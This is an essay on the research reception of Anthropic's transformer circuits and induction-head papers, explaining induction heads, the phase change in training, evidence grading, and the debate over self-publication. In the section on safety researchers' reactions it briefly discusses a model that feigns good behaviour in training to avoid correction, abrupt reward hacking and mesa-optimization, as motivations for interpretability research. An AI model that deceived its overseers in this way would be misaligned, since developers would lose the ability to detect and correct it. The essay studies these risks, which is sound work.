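# How researchers received the transformer circuits and induction-head papers of 2021 and 2022

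## The two papers and what they claimed

A transformer is the type of neural network behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other large language model. Engineers write the code that builds and trains a transformer, but the training process produces the billions of numerical weights that encode what the model has learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the computations inside such a network, roughly as a programmer might work back from a compiled program to readable source code. The term also refers to the research community that took up this aim.

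Two web articles from the AI company Anthropic tried to work out how language models compute their outputs, as an earlier project in the online journal Distill had tried to do for a vision model. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) analyzed some very small transformers and found a recurring component, which they named the induction head. Eleven weeks later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that the same component might explain most of what large language models learn from the text they are given. Both papers were published without peer review. AI safety researchers, academics who already studied the insides of language models, and machine learning theorists all responded, and much of their disagreement is about how far a result from a two-layer model applies to the models people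 use.

### Inside a transformer

A language model of this kind predicts the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, which had about 50,000 entries in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. At each position the model outputs a number, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and a model that cuts its loss on a token by 0.7 nats about doubles the probability it gives to that token.

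In his blog post *Transformers for software engineers* (Made of Bugs), Nelson Elhage, the first author of the framework paper, describes the model as a state vector at each token position and a stack of layers that can only add to it. In GPT-3 that vector has 12,288 numbers. Its initial value comes from a table that stores one vector per vocabulary entry. Each layer reads the vector and adds the result of its computation, and a final matrix produces the logits. The running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel because a later layer can read what an earlier layer added, as long as nothing in between has erased it. The vector is also large enough for different components to use different directions without interfering with each other.

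Two types of layer alternate, and both add to the vector. An MLP layer works on each token position separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, passes that sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own output vector, scaled by the result.

Attention layers are the only place where a transformer moves information between positions. Each layer consists of many attention heads (GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads each), and a head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. The head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for every token so far. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head uses these weights to average another set of vectors, called values, then multiplies the average by a matrix and adds the result to the residual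 stream. When most of the weight falls on one earlier token, researchers say the head attends to that token.

### The framework paper

Elhage and colleagues began by making the problem much easier. They removed the MLP layers and studied transformers with zero, one or two attention layers, which they call toy models. They also left out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling step, because they considered them superficial. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads in a normal model interact with them, so the authors estimated that without MLP layers they could hope to understand less than the remaining third. They call the omission of MLP layers "a major weakness of our work".

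In return, they got a model whose equations a person can rearrange by hand to make it easier to read, without changing what it computes.

Take the heads. The usual description of an attention layer stacks the results of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and the same product becomes a sum:

$$W_O\,[r^1; r^2; \ldots] = \sum_h W_O^h\, r^h$$

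Here $r^h$ is the result of head $h$ and $W_O^h$ is its block of the matrix. The heads in a layer therefore work independently, and each adds its own output to the residual stream, so a researcher can study them one at a time.

Each head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and output, which appear in the equations only in pairs. The product of the query and key matrices, which Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product of the value and output matrices, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the attended position and how that affects the prediction. The two circuits are separable. If researchers run an attention-only model once to record all its attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen, the rest of the computation is linear. This formulation is meant for interpreting the weights and would be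 far too slow as a way to implement attention.

The remaining trick is path expansion. A one-layer attention-only model is a product: embed the token, apply the attention layer (which passes its input along and adds the heads' outputs), then convert to logits. Multiply out the brackets and the product turns into a sum,

$$T = \mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E \;+\; \sum_h A^h \otimes (W_U W_{OV}^h W_E)$$

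where $W_E$ is the embedding, $W_U$ the final matrix that yields logits, $A^h$ the attention pattern of head $h$ and $W_{OV}^h$ its OV circuit. The symbol $\otimes$ keeps apart what happens between positions (on its left) and what happens to the vector at each position (on its right). Every term is a complete path from input token to output prediction. The first goes straight down the residual stream without looking at any other token, so all it can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the others runs through one head and amounts to a huge table: if the head attends to this token, raise or lower the chance of that one. Elhage and colleagues read the tables of a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token A changes the chance that C follows B.

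"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" raises the question of whether this counts as understanding the model. It compares understanding a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database. According to the paper, there is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but there is still far too much for anybody to hold in their head. One of the model's tables has about 2.5 billion entries.

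A second-layer head can build on first-layer heads because it computes its queries, keys and values from a residual stream that already contains their output. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls the three possibilities Q-, K- and V-composition. V-composition chains two movements of information into one longer movement. Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, which matters more because the attention between two tokens can then depend on other tokens as well. In the two-layer model analyzed in the paper, V-composition contributed little to the predictions. The important interaction was K-composition between a single first-layer head and a few second-layer heads.

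(The original diagram of this overstated the neatness. Chris Olah, who led the project, later reported a software bug in the calculation behind it, and the corrected figure shows somewhat more composition: two of the second-layer heads also draw on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The role of the main first-layer head did not change.)

### An induction head at work

Those second-layer heads are the induction heads. Both papers test them on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which the phrase "The Dursleys" appears several times. The model receives the phrase as the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When it reaches "The D" for the second time, the right next token is "urs", which would be a very odd guess for anyone who had not seen the name before.

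The first of the two heads is a previous-token head. At every position, regardless of the text, it attends to the token one step back and writes a record of that token into the residual stream. The residual stream at the first "urs" therefore encodes, in different directions, that the current token is "urs" and that the previous token was "D". Likewise, at the first "leys", it includes a record that the previous token was "urs".

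The induction head, one layer up, computes its keys from those records. At the second "D", its query matches any position whose record is "D", so the head attends to the first "urs". The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit then copies the token at that position by raising its logit, which makes "urs" more probable. One step later, "urs" is the current token, so the head attends to the first "leys", whose record is "urs", and "leys" becomes more probable. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a marker at the start of the text and has almost no effect.

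If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. This improves predictions on average but sometimes makes them worse. In the same paragraph, "Mrs" is followed twice by "Dursley" before the first "Mrs Potter" appears. Olsson and colleagues tracked both cases through training and found that once induction heads had formed, the model became much better at predicting "leys" and noticeably worse at predicting "Potter", where it now predicted the "D" of "Dursley".

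A single attention layer has no good way to do this. In the first layer, the key at "urs" depends only on "urs" and its position, since nothing has yet recorded which token came before it. The score between the current "D" and an earlier "urs" is therefore the same whether that "urs" followed a "D" or some other letter. At best, such a head can learn from its training data that "urs" can plausibly follow "D", and copy it on that basis.

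In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to always get the induction task right. They measure size as the number of heads times the dimension of the model's vectors times the bits of precision in its arithmetic. For a text of $n$ tokens, the one-layer model's size must grow at least in proportion to $n$. A two-layer model can do it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed dimension and precision that grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

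Their proof uses a puzzle about messages. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob wants one of them. Alice does not know which, and she may send him only one message. This message is known to require at least $k$ bits. In the proof, Alice's bits alternate in a text with tokens that Bob chooses. Bob puts a question mark right before the bit he wants, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task will output the bit Bob wants. But the output of a one-layer head is a weighted average, which splits into a sum over Alice's tokens and a sum over Bob's. Alice could therefore send only her sums, a few numbers for each head, and Bob could finish the calculation. If a small model could solve the task, this message would be shorter than $k$ bits, which is impossible.

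Elhage and colleagues had no such proof in 2021, but they tested their account of the two-layer case in two ways. First, they fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that knowing which words go together could not help. The heads still attended where the theory predicted. Second, they examined the weights directly. A matrix that copies tokens, or matches them with themselves, should have mostly positive eigenvalues. Every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues in both its copying and its matching matrix, though the way they had picked out these heads did not guarantee this.

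### The hypothesis about in-context learning

Two-layer models without MLP layers aren't used in practice. Olsson and colleagues wanted to draw conclusions about the models people do use, but they couldn't rely on reading weights because they had no framework for circuits that run through MLP layers. They made an indirect case instead, and compared their approach to that of a neuroscientist who watches a brain develop and studies patients with injuries to one part of it.

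"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" used "induction head" for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to appear together. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined the term by behaviour alone, as any head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). A head can therefore qualify whatever its internal mechanism. According to the paper, GPT-2, for one, seems to have a second mechanism, in which an earlier head passes along the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

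"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" hypothesizes that induction heads might be "the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. This includes fuzzy induction heads, which find an earlier token similar to the current one and predict something similar to the token that followed it. Such a head could translate a French sentence by finding the French word that corresponds to the current word and predicting a translation of the next French word.

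Olsson and colleagues define in-context learning as the fall in loss at later tokens of a text, whatever the cause. They discuss but do not adopt the narrower meaning most people have in mind, few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Their in-context learning score is the difference between the average loss on the 500th token and on the 50th. The order of subtraction differs between their definition and their reported results, but a larger drop in loss means better in-context learning. They concede that 50 and 500 are somewhat arbitrary, and show that other choices give similar results.

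For "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022), the researchers trained or gathered 34 models. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had MLP layers. Twelve more had the same designs but were trained only on books. Six were models that Anthropic also used in other projects, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The last four were part of an experiment with a modified architecture. The researchers saved snapshots of every model during training and scored the attention heads in each snapshot. They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, each time removing one head and measuring the effect on the model. They did this only in the small models, because the computation needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than the size of the model.

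The central finding is a sudden change early in training, which the paper calls the phase change. Up to about 2.5 billion tokens of training text, the models show less than 0.15 nats of in-context learning. By about 5 billion tokens they show roughly 0.4, and the figure hardly changes afterwards. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads appear in the same window, as does a visible bump in the loss curve, which otherwise flattens smoothly. One-layer models never go through the phase change, and never develop induction heads or much in-context learning.

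Olsson and colleagues placed the window in which induction heads form at 1 to 3 billion tokens for their small models, but *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that it depends on the training set-up. With smaller batches or shorter contexts, the heads form after fewer tokens. The finding that the loss drops as the heads form has held up better, at least in a controlled setting. In the experiments of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer's accuracy on its task jumped to 99.99% just as induction circuits formed, and cutting the first-layer heads' direct route to the output at that point lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

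The authors point out that, oddly, the score after the phase change is about the same for every model, whether it has two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, which the score doesn't cover. Since tiny models score about as well as much larger ones, the score presumably misses much of what first impressed people about in-context learning.

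### The six arguments and their grades

Olsson and colleagues set out their case as six arguments:

1. Induction heads form in the same early window in which in-context learning jumps.
2. A change of architecture that lets induction heads form sooner moves the jump along with them.
3. Small models lose most of their in-context learning when someone removes their induction heads.
4. Some heads in a large model that meet the narrow copying definition also translate and match abstract patterns.
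5. The mechanism known from small models ought to produce in-context learning, and it could work on abstract features as easily as on literal tokens.
6. The measurements look alike from the smallest models to the largest, so the simplest guess is that the mechanism is the same.

The second is an experiment that changed the keys in attention heads. A one-layer model ordinarily can't form induction heads because a key cannot contain the previous token. The authors therefore gave each head an adjustable blend of the current token's key and the previous token's key, which they called smeared keys. One-layer models with smeared keys went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and two-layer models with smeared keys went through it earlier than usual. This makes it hard to believe that induction heads and the jump in in-context learning coincide by chance. The experiment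 is weaker evidence about large models. The authors conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a big rise in in-context learning, but allow that other mechanisms may also contribute in larger models.

The authors consider the ablations in their third argument the strongest evidence. They ran the model once and recorded its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the other heads fixed to the recorded patterns. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. For most other heads, removing one raised the in-context learning score, because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more room to improve with context. The experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. Removing a head can disrupt later neurons that didn't really depend on it, or an important mechanism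 may use two heads but still work with one. In one of these models, removing a particular induction head moved the score opposite to the expected direction, which the authors list as an unexplained curiosity.

For the fourth argument, the researchers picked out a few striking heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One attends to the right words across English, French and German. Another handles a made-up task in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, such as "March snake" or "purple pineapple", and has a number that depends on the type of pair. This head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct type. Both heads also copy random sequences, so they are induction heads by the strict definition. The researchers guessed that such heads match on more abstract features than simple induction heads do, but they could not check the weights.

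*HeadVis*, a 2026 paper by Luger, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic, found induction heads at all depths of Claude Haiku 3.5, with literal copying common in early layers and fuzzier matching in the middle ones. When one head reaches "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit matches on the vowel sound, and its OV circuit copies the line break just as a literal induction head would. So fuzzy induction is real, and the split into QK and OV describes it well in this head. A few well-chosen heads cannot show how much of a large model's in-context learning such heads account for.

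Olsson and colleagues published a table grading their own evidence for the claim that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning and for their actual hypothesis, that they contribute the *majority* of it. For small attention-only models, they graded the evidence for both claims "strong, causal". For small models with MLP layers, the evidence for "some" was still strong and causal, but the evidence for "majority" was medium. For large models, the evidence for both claims was medium, correlational and mechanistic for "some" but only correlational for "majority". Later critics emphasized that the evidence was strongest for the models least like the ones people care about.

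Even the "medium" grade for the majority claim in large models is weaker than it looks, because it rests on only one of the six arguments, the coincidence in time. The table takes the best grade that any argument earned. The separate tables grade the architecture experiment as weak, the abstract heads as plausibility and the extrapolation from small models as analogy, and they don't grade the arguments from ablation and from the known mechanism. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, saved at doubling intervals, and by its own token counts at most one of those falls between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A coincidence is less surprising with so few points, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

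"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also offers a rival explanation, which it presents as the most compelling of the alternatives. The phase change may be when a model first learns to combine heads across layers. Induction heads would form then, along with other combinations that a small model has no room for. In a big enough model, those other combinations could account for most of the in-context learning, and every curve in the paper would look the same.

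## First reactions among AI safety researchers

The framework paper came out on December 22, 2021. The fullest early response appeared before the end of the month on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers discuss their work. Evan Hubinger, who wrote it, studied how a trained network might come to pursue goals its developers never intended. He said the new work was clearly the most exciting progress in interpretability since the vision circuits project in Distill.

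Hubinger was already sympathetic to this kind of research. He had recommended the vision paper *Zoom In* to the same forum, and before that he had written about Chris Olah's belief that machine learning should be more like the natural sciences and look for understanding first. He was glad to see the approach reach language models, which he had argued were the important case. He also liked that the work looked for mechanisms, the actual building blocks of the model, and thought this set it apart from tools that other researchers built to help people predict what a model will do. Such a tool can predict well even if its output corresponds to nothing inside the model.

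The post drew four comments. A forum member posting as A Ray called the work "head-and-shoulders, the best language model interpretability work to date", and praised its combination of thorough theory with detailed real examples. Ray also suggested reordering a transformer's layers to see which circuits form. Some researchers had already built reordered models called "sandwich" transformers, which put more of the attention layers near the input and more of the MLP layers near the output. The smeared-key experiment in the induction-heads paper was similar, but changed the architecture in a different way.

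Another commenter wondered whether transformers were worth interpreting at all, suggesting that they might be too general and that researchers should perhaps design a model that is easier to read. The commenter imagined a network with labelled slots, like the registers in a processor, for the subject of a sentence, the verb and so on. Anyone could look in the subject slot to see what the model had stored there, whereas in a transformer this information could be anywhere in the residual stream.

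The framework paper gives some support to this worry. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and those neurons have to communicate through the stream with just as many neurons in the later layers. They therefore expected the stream's vectors to be unusually hard to interpret, which is partly why they traced paths through the model instead. But they wanted to understand the models people were already using, and a more readable replacement would not have helped with that.

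Hubinger's post was largely a response to the authors' videos, about half of which covered work that nobody had written up yet. One author explained in the comments that the first paper matched roughly the first half of the series and that a second paper was coming. Some of the praise from December 2021 was therefore for results available only in the videos. On the page that hosts the recordings, Transformer Circuits Thread's *Transformer Circuit Videos*, the authors compared them to talks about early results at a research group meeting and asked viewers to take them "with a big grain of salt".

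### The induction bump

Hubinger was most fascinated by the "induction bump", a visible kink in the loss curve at the point in training when induction heads form. Olah had first noticed it in a two-layer model. He asked which tokens the model had become better or worse at predicting across the bump, and that led him to in-context learning. To Hubinger's knowledge, nobody had previously analyzed an abrupt change during training in such detail at the level of circuits.

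Hubinger cared about the abrupt formation of induction heads because of what it might imply about deception. Safety researchers worry about a model that behaves well in training only because it has worked out that bad behaviour would get it corrected. Many of their accounts of how such a model could arise include a sudden transition. Developers might catch a clumsy early version of deception if it developed slowly, but if it developed abruptly, a model could pass a test on one snapshot and be quite different a few snapshots later. Hubinger argued that if one abrupt change had occurred in ordinary training runs, there could well be others, including in models that companies had already trained. He did not suggest that induction heads themselves have anything to do with deception.

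Olsson and colleagues made a similar argument in their March 2022 paper. They noted that reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, can also emerge abruptly, and they hoped that studying one abrupt change closely would teach them about others. They too wrote that, as far as they knew, the change they studied was the first phase change in machine learning with a mechanistic explanation. They thank Hubinger for detailed correspondence about the paper, so their agreement with him isn't independent confirmation of his view.

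"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also addressed the concern about mesa-optimization, a term that Hubinger and several co-authors coined in 2019 for the possibility that a trained model contains an optimization process with its own objective. In-context learning is an obvious place to look for such a process because the model adapts while its weights stay fixed. Olsson and colleagues reported that induction heads were the main mechanism for in-context learning, at least in small models, and that they had seen no evidence of mesa-optimizers. This is reassuring about small models but provides very little evidence about large ones, whose mechanisms the researchers could not interpret.

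The induction bump is visible in the loss curve because it is very large, so it may be a poor guide to more dangerous changes. The curve averages over huge numbers of tokens, and induction helps with almost any text that repeats itself. Olsson and colleagues remark that many interesting abilities, such as arithmetic, would have only a tiny effect on the same curve. A tendency to deceive, which might show up only in rare situations, would presumably be even harder to see. Hubinger noted that even the induction bump is easy to miss until someone breaks the loss down by token. That breakdown helps only if the sample contains text on which the new behaviour makes a difference. His inference that other changes may be hidden seems right, but Olah found this one by starting from a kink in the curve, and that method would probably miss them.

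A change during training also differs from a change between models. In their discussion of safety, Olsson and colleagues warn that behaviour that shifts abruptly from one scale to the next is hard to prepare for. Induction heads, however, appear partway through the training of small and large models alike. Olsson and colleagues say the closest comparison is grokking, in which a network that has long since memorized its training examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. Studying either one doesn't help a developer much in predicting what the next, larger model will be able to do.

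### What Hubinger doubted

Hubinger accepted that induction heads were a basic building block, but he did not think this explained in-context learning, which he and the videos called "meta-learning". Even if induction heads did drive most of it, he still saw a big open research question in how a component that finds an earlier match and copies what came next can give rise to the complicated things that large models do.

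In a footnote, Hubinger suggested some places to start. One was the theoretical question of what a model made only of many layers of induction heads could compute, and whether it could in principle carry out any computation. Another was why language models get stuck in loops. Induction heads are a plausible cause, because they continue any passage that has begun to repeat. The most concrete was about a neuron that responds to "an" and helps predict whether a vowel or a consonant comes next. He said the neuron could pick up from the text when vowels were supposed to appear, and did not rely only on a fixed list of "an" tokens. If models work only by induction, then induction must somehow produce this behaviour, and he could not see how.

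Fuzzy induction heads partly answer Hubinger's question. Olsson and colleagues suggest that a head can match on meaning without any new mechanism if earlier layers have placed similar words close together in the residual stream. Much of what remains to be explained is then in those earlier layers, which include MLP layers that nobody could interpret at the time. The suggestion also covers only what one head can do with good inputs, whereas Hubinger had asked what many heads do together. Later evidence suggests that he was right to be cautious. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with another type of head in 12 models and found that few-shot learning in the larger models depends mainly on the other type.

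Hubinger's second doubt was about the in-context learning score, which is about the same for models of every size after the bump. He wrote that he almost didn't believe this could be the end of the story, since anyone who has used both small and large models can see that the large ones do much more interesting things with their context. He found it very strange that this difference should only lower the loss throughout a text, without making the loss improve more from the beginning of the text to the end.

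Olsson and colleagues also listed this similarity between small and large models among their unexplained curiosities. Even when they measured the drop in loss up to the last token of the context, the 8,192nd, the models differed only slightly. Around the 100th token, small models even improved a little faster than large ones, which the researchers attributed to large models having already made the easy gains. They suggested that large models gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens partly because they contain more information about the world and depend less on the text.

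They added that equal scores may not mean equal achievement, because an equal drop in loss means only that the probability of the right token grew by the same factor. In a made-up example, a small model's loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 between the 50th and the 500th token, and a large model's falls from 2.4 to 2.0, so both score 0.4. The typical probability of the right token rises from 5.0% to 7.4% in the small model and from 9.1% to 13.5% in the large one. The large model has also used up the easy improvements by then, so the remaining ones are probably harder to find. They therefore called the constant score "strange" rather than "shocking", and said that it still seemed mysterious to them.

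This answer shows where the advantage of large models is, and it makes the constant score less puzzling. The paper defines in-context learning broadly enough to include getting a lot out of the first ten tokens. A score that began at the first token should therefore favour the large models, and the score is constant partly because the measurement starts after most of the difference has formed. This doesn't explain what Hubinger had noticed, though. He was thinking of striking behaviour on particular tasks, and ordinary text rarely contains anything like a list of worked examples followed by a new problem, so a model could get much better at such tasks while an average over 10,000 samples of text barely changed. Olsson and colleagues admit that their definition "fails to isolate specific behaviors of interest".

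Hubinger guessed that more phase changes occur unnoticed later in training. The score after the bump gives no sign of them, but Olsson and colleagues accept that a lot could be changing while the score stays flat. Hubinger also guessed that meta-learning might really be task recognition, meaning that the model already knows the task and uses the prompt only to work out which one it is facing. Olsson and colleagues were wary of the word "metalearning" because it suggests that the model learns a new ability. Neither paper tested the task-recognition idea, but it would at least fit the early advantage of large models, because a model that already knows more kinds of text should need fewer tokens to tell which kind it is reading.

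### Reading the papers

The papers came with an unusual amount of explanatory material. The framework paper links to videos beside its sections, the project's website has exercises, and readers of the induction-heads paper can move a cursor over a passage from *Harry Potter* to see where a head attends at each token. Ray's praise for the detailed examples suggests that this material helped some experienced readers, but many others struggled.

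Neel Nanda, a co-author of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, had worked with Olah at Anthropic and then left. In a three-hour recording, *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, he called it the coolest paper he had ever had the privilege of working on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". He read through the paper and commented on what he thought was underrated, what was a waste of time and what he expected to replicate. He made another recording about the induction-heads paper with Charles Frye, who taught machine learning at Full-Stack Deep Learning, but they got only partway through. By the time Filan (2023), the host of a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed him about both papers, Nanda was producing teaching material for the field and about to join DeepMind.

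Two responses to the walkthrough came from people who had found the paper difficult. One was a master's student in AI with a background in mathematics, who had read the paper for a reading group after an earlier attempt "with little success". The student wrote that the video was most useful for showing which parts of the mathematics mattered and which, like the tensor products, did not. Another viewer was enthusiastic but still had not quite figured the paper out, and had the most trouble with induction heads, the paper's main discovery, even after hearing a co-author explain them.

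Callum McDougall's explainer, *Induction heads illustrated*, used diagrams to show how induction heads work, and a reader thanked him for some "mental scaffolding" before the more detailed material. Course notes from Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, summarize the induction-heads paper's argument about the phase change and explain its methods for scoring in-context learning and prefix matching.

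*Explaining the transformer circuits framework by example* is for people who have read the framework paper and are still confused. Its author had been confused too, understanding the algebra of the QK and OV circuits but having no intuition for what they did in practice, and so trained a model small enough to show it. The model has one layer and one attention head, and was trained to read between two and six whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. A reader who knows what the two circuits are for can guess that the QK circuit should make the head attend to the largest number, and the OV circuit should copy whatever the head attends to.

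The weights confirm this. When the OV circuit is plotted as a grid of every number against every other, it has a bright diagonal, which means that each number raises its own logit most. The same plot of the QK circuit is unreadable, because the model also uses information about position, which the paper's formula for the circuit leaves out. Once the author added the position vectors, the plot showed that larger numbers drew more attention.

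The same explainer then tries a model with an MLP layer, the case that Elhage and colleagues had set aside. This one adds two numbers. The neurons apply a nonlinear function halfway along the path from input token to output, so the OV circuit no longer multiplies out into a single table. It breaks into two:

$$W_{in} W_O W_V W_E \quad\text{and}\quad W_U W_{out}$$

The first table shows how each input token affects each neuron, and the second shows how each neuron affects each possible output. The QK circuit is unchanged, because the head decides where to attend before the MLP layer runs. In the plots, the input to many neurons rose and fell periodically as the number increased. This pattern led the author to an algorithm based on trigonometric functions, which Nanda had already found in a network trained on modular addition. The algorithm accounted for most, but not all, of the model's performance.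 So the framework could still help with a very small MLP layer if the researcher had a good idea of what the neurons might be computing.

Nanda also published an annotated reading list for newcomers, in which he said which parts of his own papers to read and which to skip. He recommended studying the residual stream, the two circuits and induction heads closely in the framework paper, and skipping the tensor products and eigenvalues, which he thought gave the least insight for the effort. In the induction-heads paper, he recommended the definitions, the first argument (that induction heads and in-context learning appear together), the fourth (that some of these heads also translate and match patterns), and getting a rough idea of the methods. He said readers could skip the rest because the paper went "way overboard on rigour".

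This advice is sensible for somebody who wants to learn the ideas quickly, but it is a poor guide to how well the papers supported them. The eigenvalues were one of the framework paper's two tests of the induction mechanism, and the third argument contains the ablations, which Olsson and colleagues considered their strongest evidence. A newcomer who followed the list would miss both and see only a correlation and a few impressive examples.

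Nanda had a more specific reservation about the first argument. He thought it was very cool that induction heads form at about the same time in all the models, but "somewhat overblown". In his own preliminary experiments, the timing seemed quite sensitive to the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and the positional encoding (how a model receives information about word order). He still found it fascinating that the timing did not depend on model size.

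There are good reasons to expect the learning rate and the positional encoding to affect the timing. A higher learning rate can get a model to the same point after fewer tokens. The positional encoding matters because the first half of the induction circuit is a head that attends one token back, which some encodings may make easier to learn. Olsson and colleagues used an unusual encoding that keeps positions out of the residual stream, which rules out the alternative mechanism they had seen in GPT-2. They also trained each model only once, and all the models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order. Their agreement on timing is therefore less impressive than agreement among models that different groups had trained in different ways. Later experiments on batch size and context length also showed that the timing depends on the training set-up.

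Nanda's reservation casts doubt on the impression that every transformer forms induction heads at a fixed point, after a few billion tokens. People watching for abrupt changes in a new training run, as Hubinger's post encouraged, could not rely on the published window to know when to look. The reservation does not challenge the link between induction heads and in-context learning. If a different learning rate makes the heads form earlier and the jump in the score moves with them, the link looks stronger, much as it did in the experiment with smeared keys.

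## Publication on the web without peer review

Anthropic published the two papers that Hubinger praised and Nanda annotated on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, without going through a journal or conference. According to the site's front page, the team would previously have submitted to the journal Distill, but Distill was on hiatus. The team instead followed the example of David Ha, a machine learning researcher who built websites for his research projects.

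Distill (2021) announced its hiatus in an essay that Chris Olah helped to draft, less than six months before the framework paper appeared. The editors had founded the journal because they believed that explanations and interactive articles suffered from not counting as real publications, and that a journal could fix this. By 2021 they had given up that belief, having found that open-minded institutions took a good article seriously wherever it appeared and that publication in a journal did not persuade conservative ones. The volunteer editors had also spent 50 hours or more on some early submissions before having to accept or reject work they had helped to shape, and several burned out.

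The essay concludes that most papers would do better if they were self-published. Authors usually ask colleagues for comments before submitting a paper, and the editors thought this informal review was often faster and more useful than formal peer review. Authors have good reason to organise it quickly, and the reviewers are trying to help someone they know rather than deciding whether a paper should be published.

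But someone who is helping a friend improve a paper is badly placed to tell them that its main claim doesn't hold up.

### The outside readers

Both papers had outside readers before publication. Elhage and colleagues thank five people for detailed feedback on the framework paper: Martin Wattenberg, Vladimir Mikulik, Jeff Wu, Evan Hubinger and Peter Hase. In the induction-heads paper, Olsson and colleagues thank fourteen correspondents, including Percy Liang and Samuel Bowman, two academics in natural language processing. Fourteen is more than the three or four referees a conference paper typically gets.

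The papers name these readers but do not include their comments. The acknowledgments therefore do not show whether a reader agreed, or which objections the authors chose not to address. The early reception is also harder to interpret because Hubinger had helped the authors with the paper before he praised it.

Below the text, each paper has a section for comments and replications, an idea the authors took from Distill. The induction-heads paper has two comments, from Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Tom Lieberum, then a master's student in Amsterdam. The authors invited them to comment because both were already working on induction heads, and both reported finding such heads in other models. The most critical remark in either comment is Lieberum's doubt about whether it is useful to ask how short a text can be for induction heads to form. The framework paper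 has two entries, both by Olah himself. One is a correction, and the other summarises follow-up research as of February 2023. In the summary, he calls the paper's lack of progress on MLP layers its biggest weakness and points readers to theories that compete with his team's.

The comments include useful checks and some honest self-criticism, but none come from an outside critic. Because the authors chose the commenters, anyone with a serious objection had to publish it elsewhere, and readers wouldn't find it alongside the paper. In many fields, journal referees are no more public than these commenters, but an editor picks them, and they can hold up publication until the authors respond.

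Distill's editors had foreseen part of this problem. They thought an important function of the journal was to be nobody's "home turf", since researchers elsewhere might feel less comfortable contributing to something that looked like one organisation's blog. Their solution was to give each project its own site, tied to no institution. The Transformer Circuits Thread has its own web address, and its front page allows for possible collaborations with other institutions. But every author of the two papers gave Anthropic as their affiliation, so the site was in effect Anthropic's home turf.

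### What the format made possible

Speed is the most obvious advantage. A machine learning conference often takes three or four months to decide on a submission, while the induction-heads paper came out eleven weeks after the framework paper.

Elhage and colleagues argue that without visualisations, researchers have to rely on summary statistics, which give a very narrow view of something as complicated as a neural network. The interactive diagrams on their web page let a reader isolate one attention head at a time.

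This matters most where a reader might suspect that the authors picked their examples. In the one-layer models, a head's effect on a skip-trigram splits into two factors:

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c)$$

Here $a$ is the earlier token, $b$ the current one and $c$ the next. The QK circuit supplies the first factor and the OV circuit the second, and neither depends on all three tokens. If one head raises the chance of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the chance of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", which nobody writes. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" calls these errors skip-trigram "bugs". It acknowledges that its printed examples were chosen to be interesting, but claims that such bugs are very common. Readers of a PDF would have to trust that claim, but readers of the website can check it by following a link to the largest entries in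 each model's tables, which the authors did not select.

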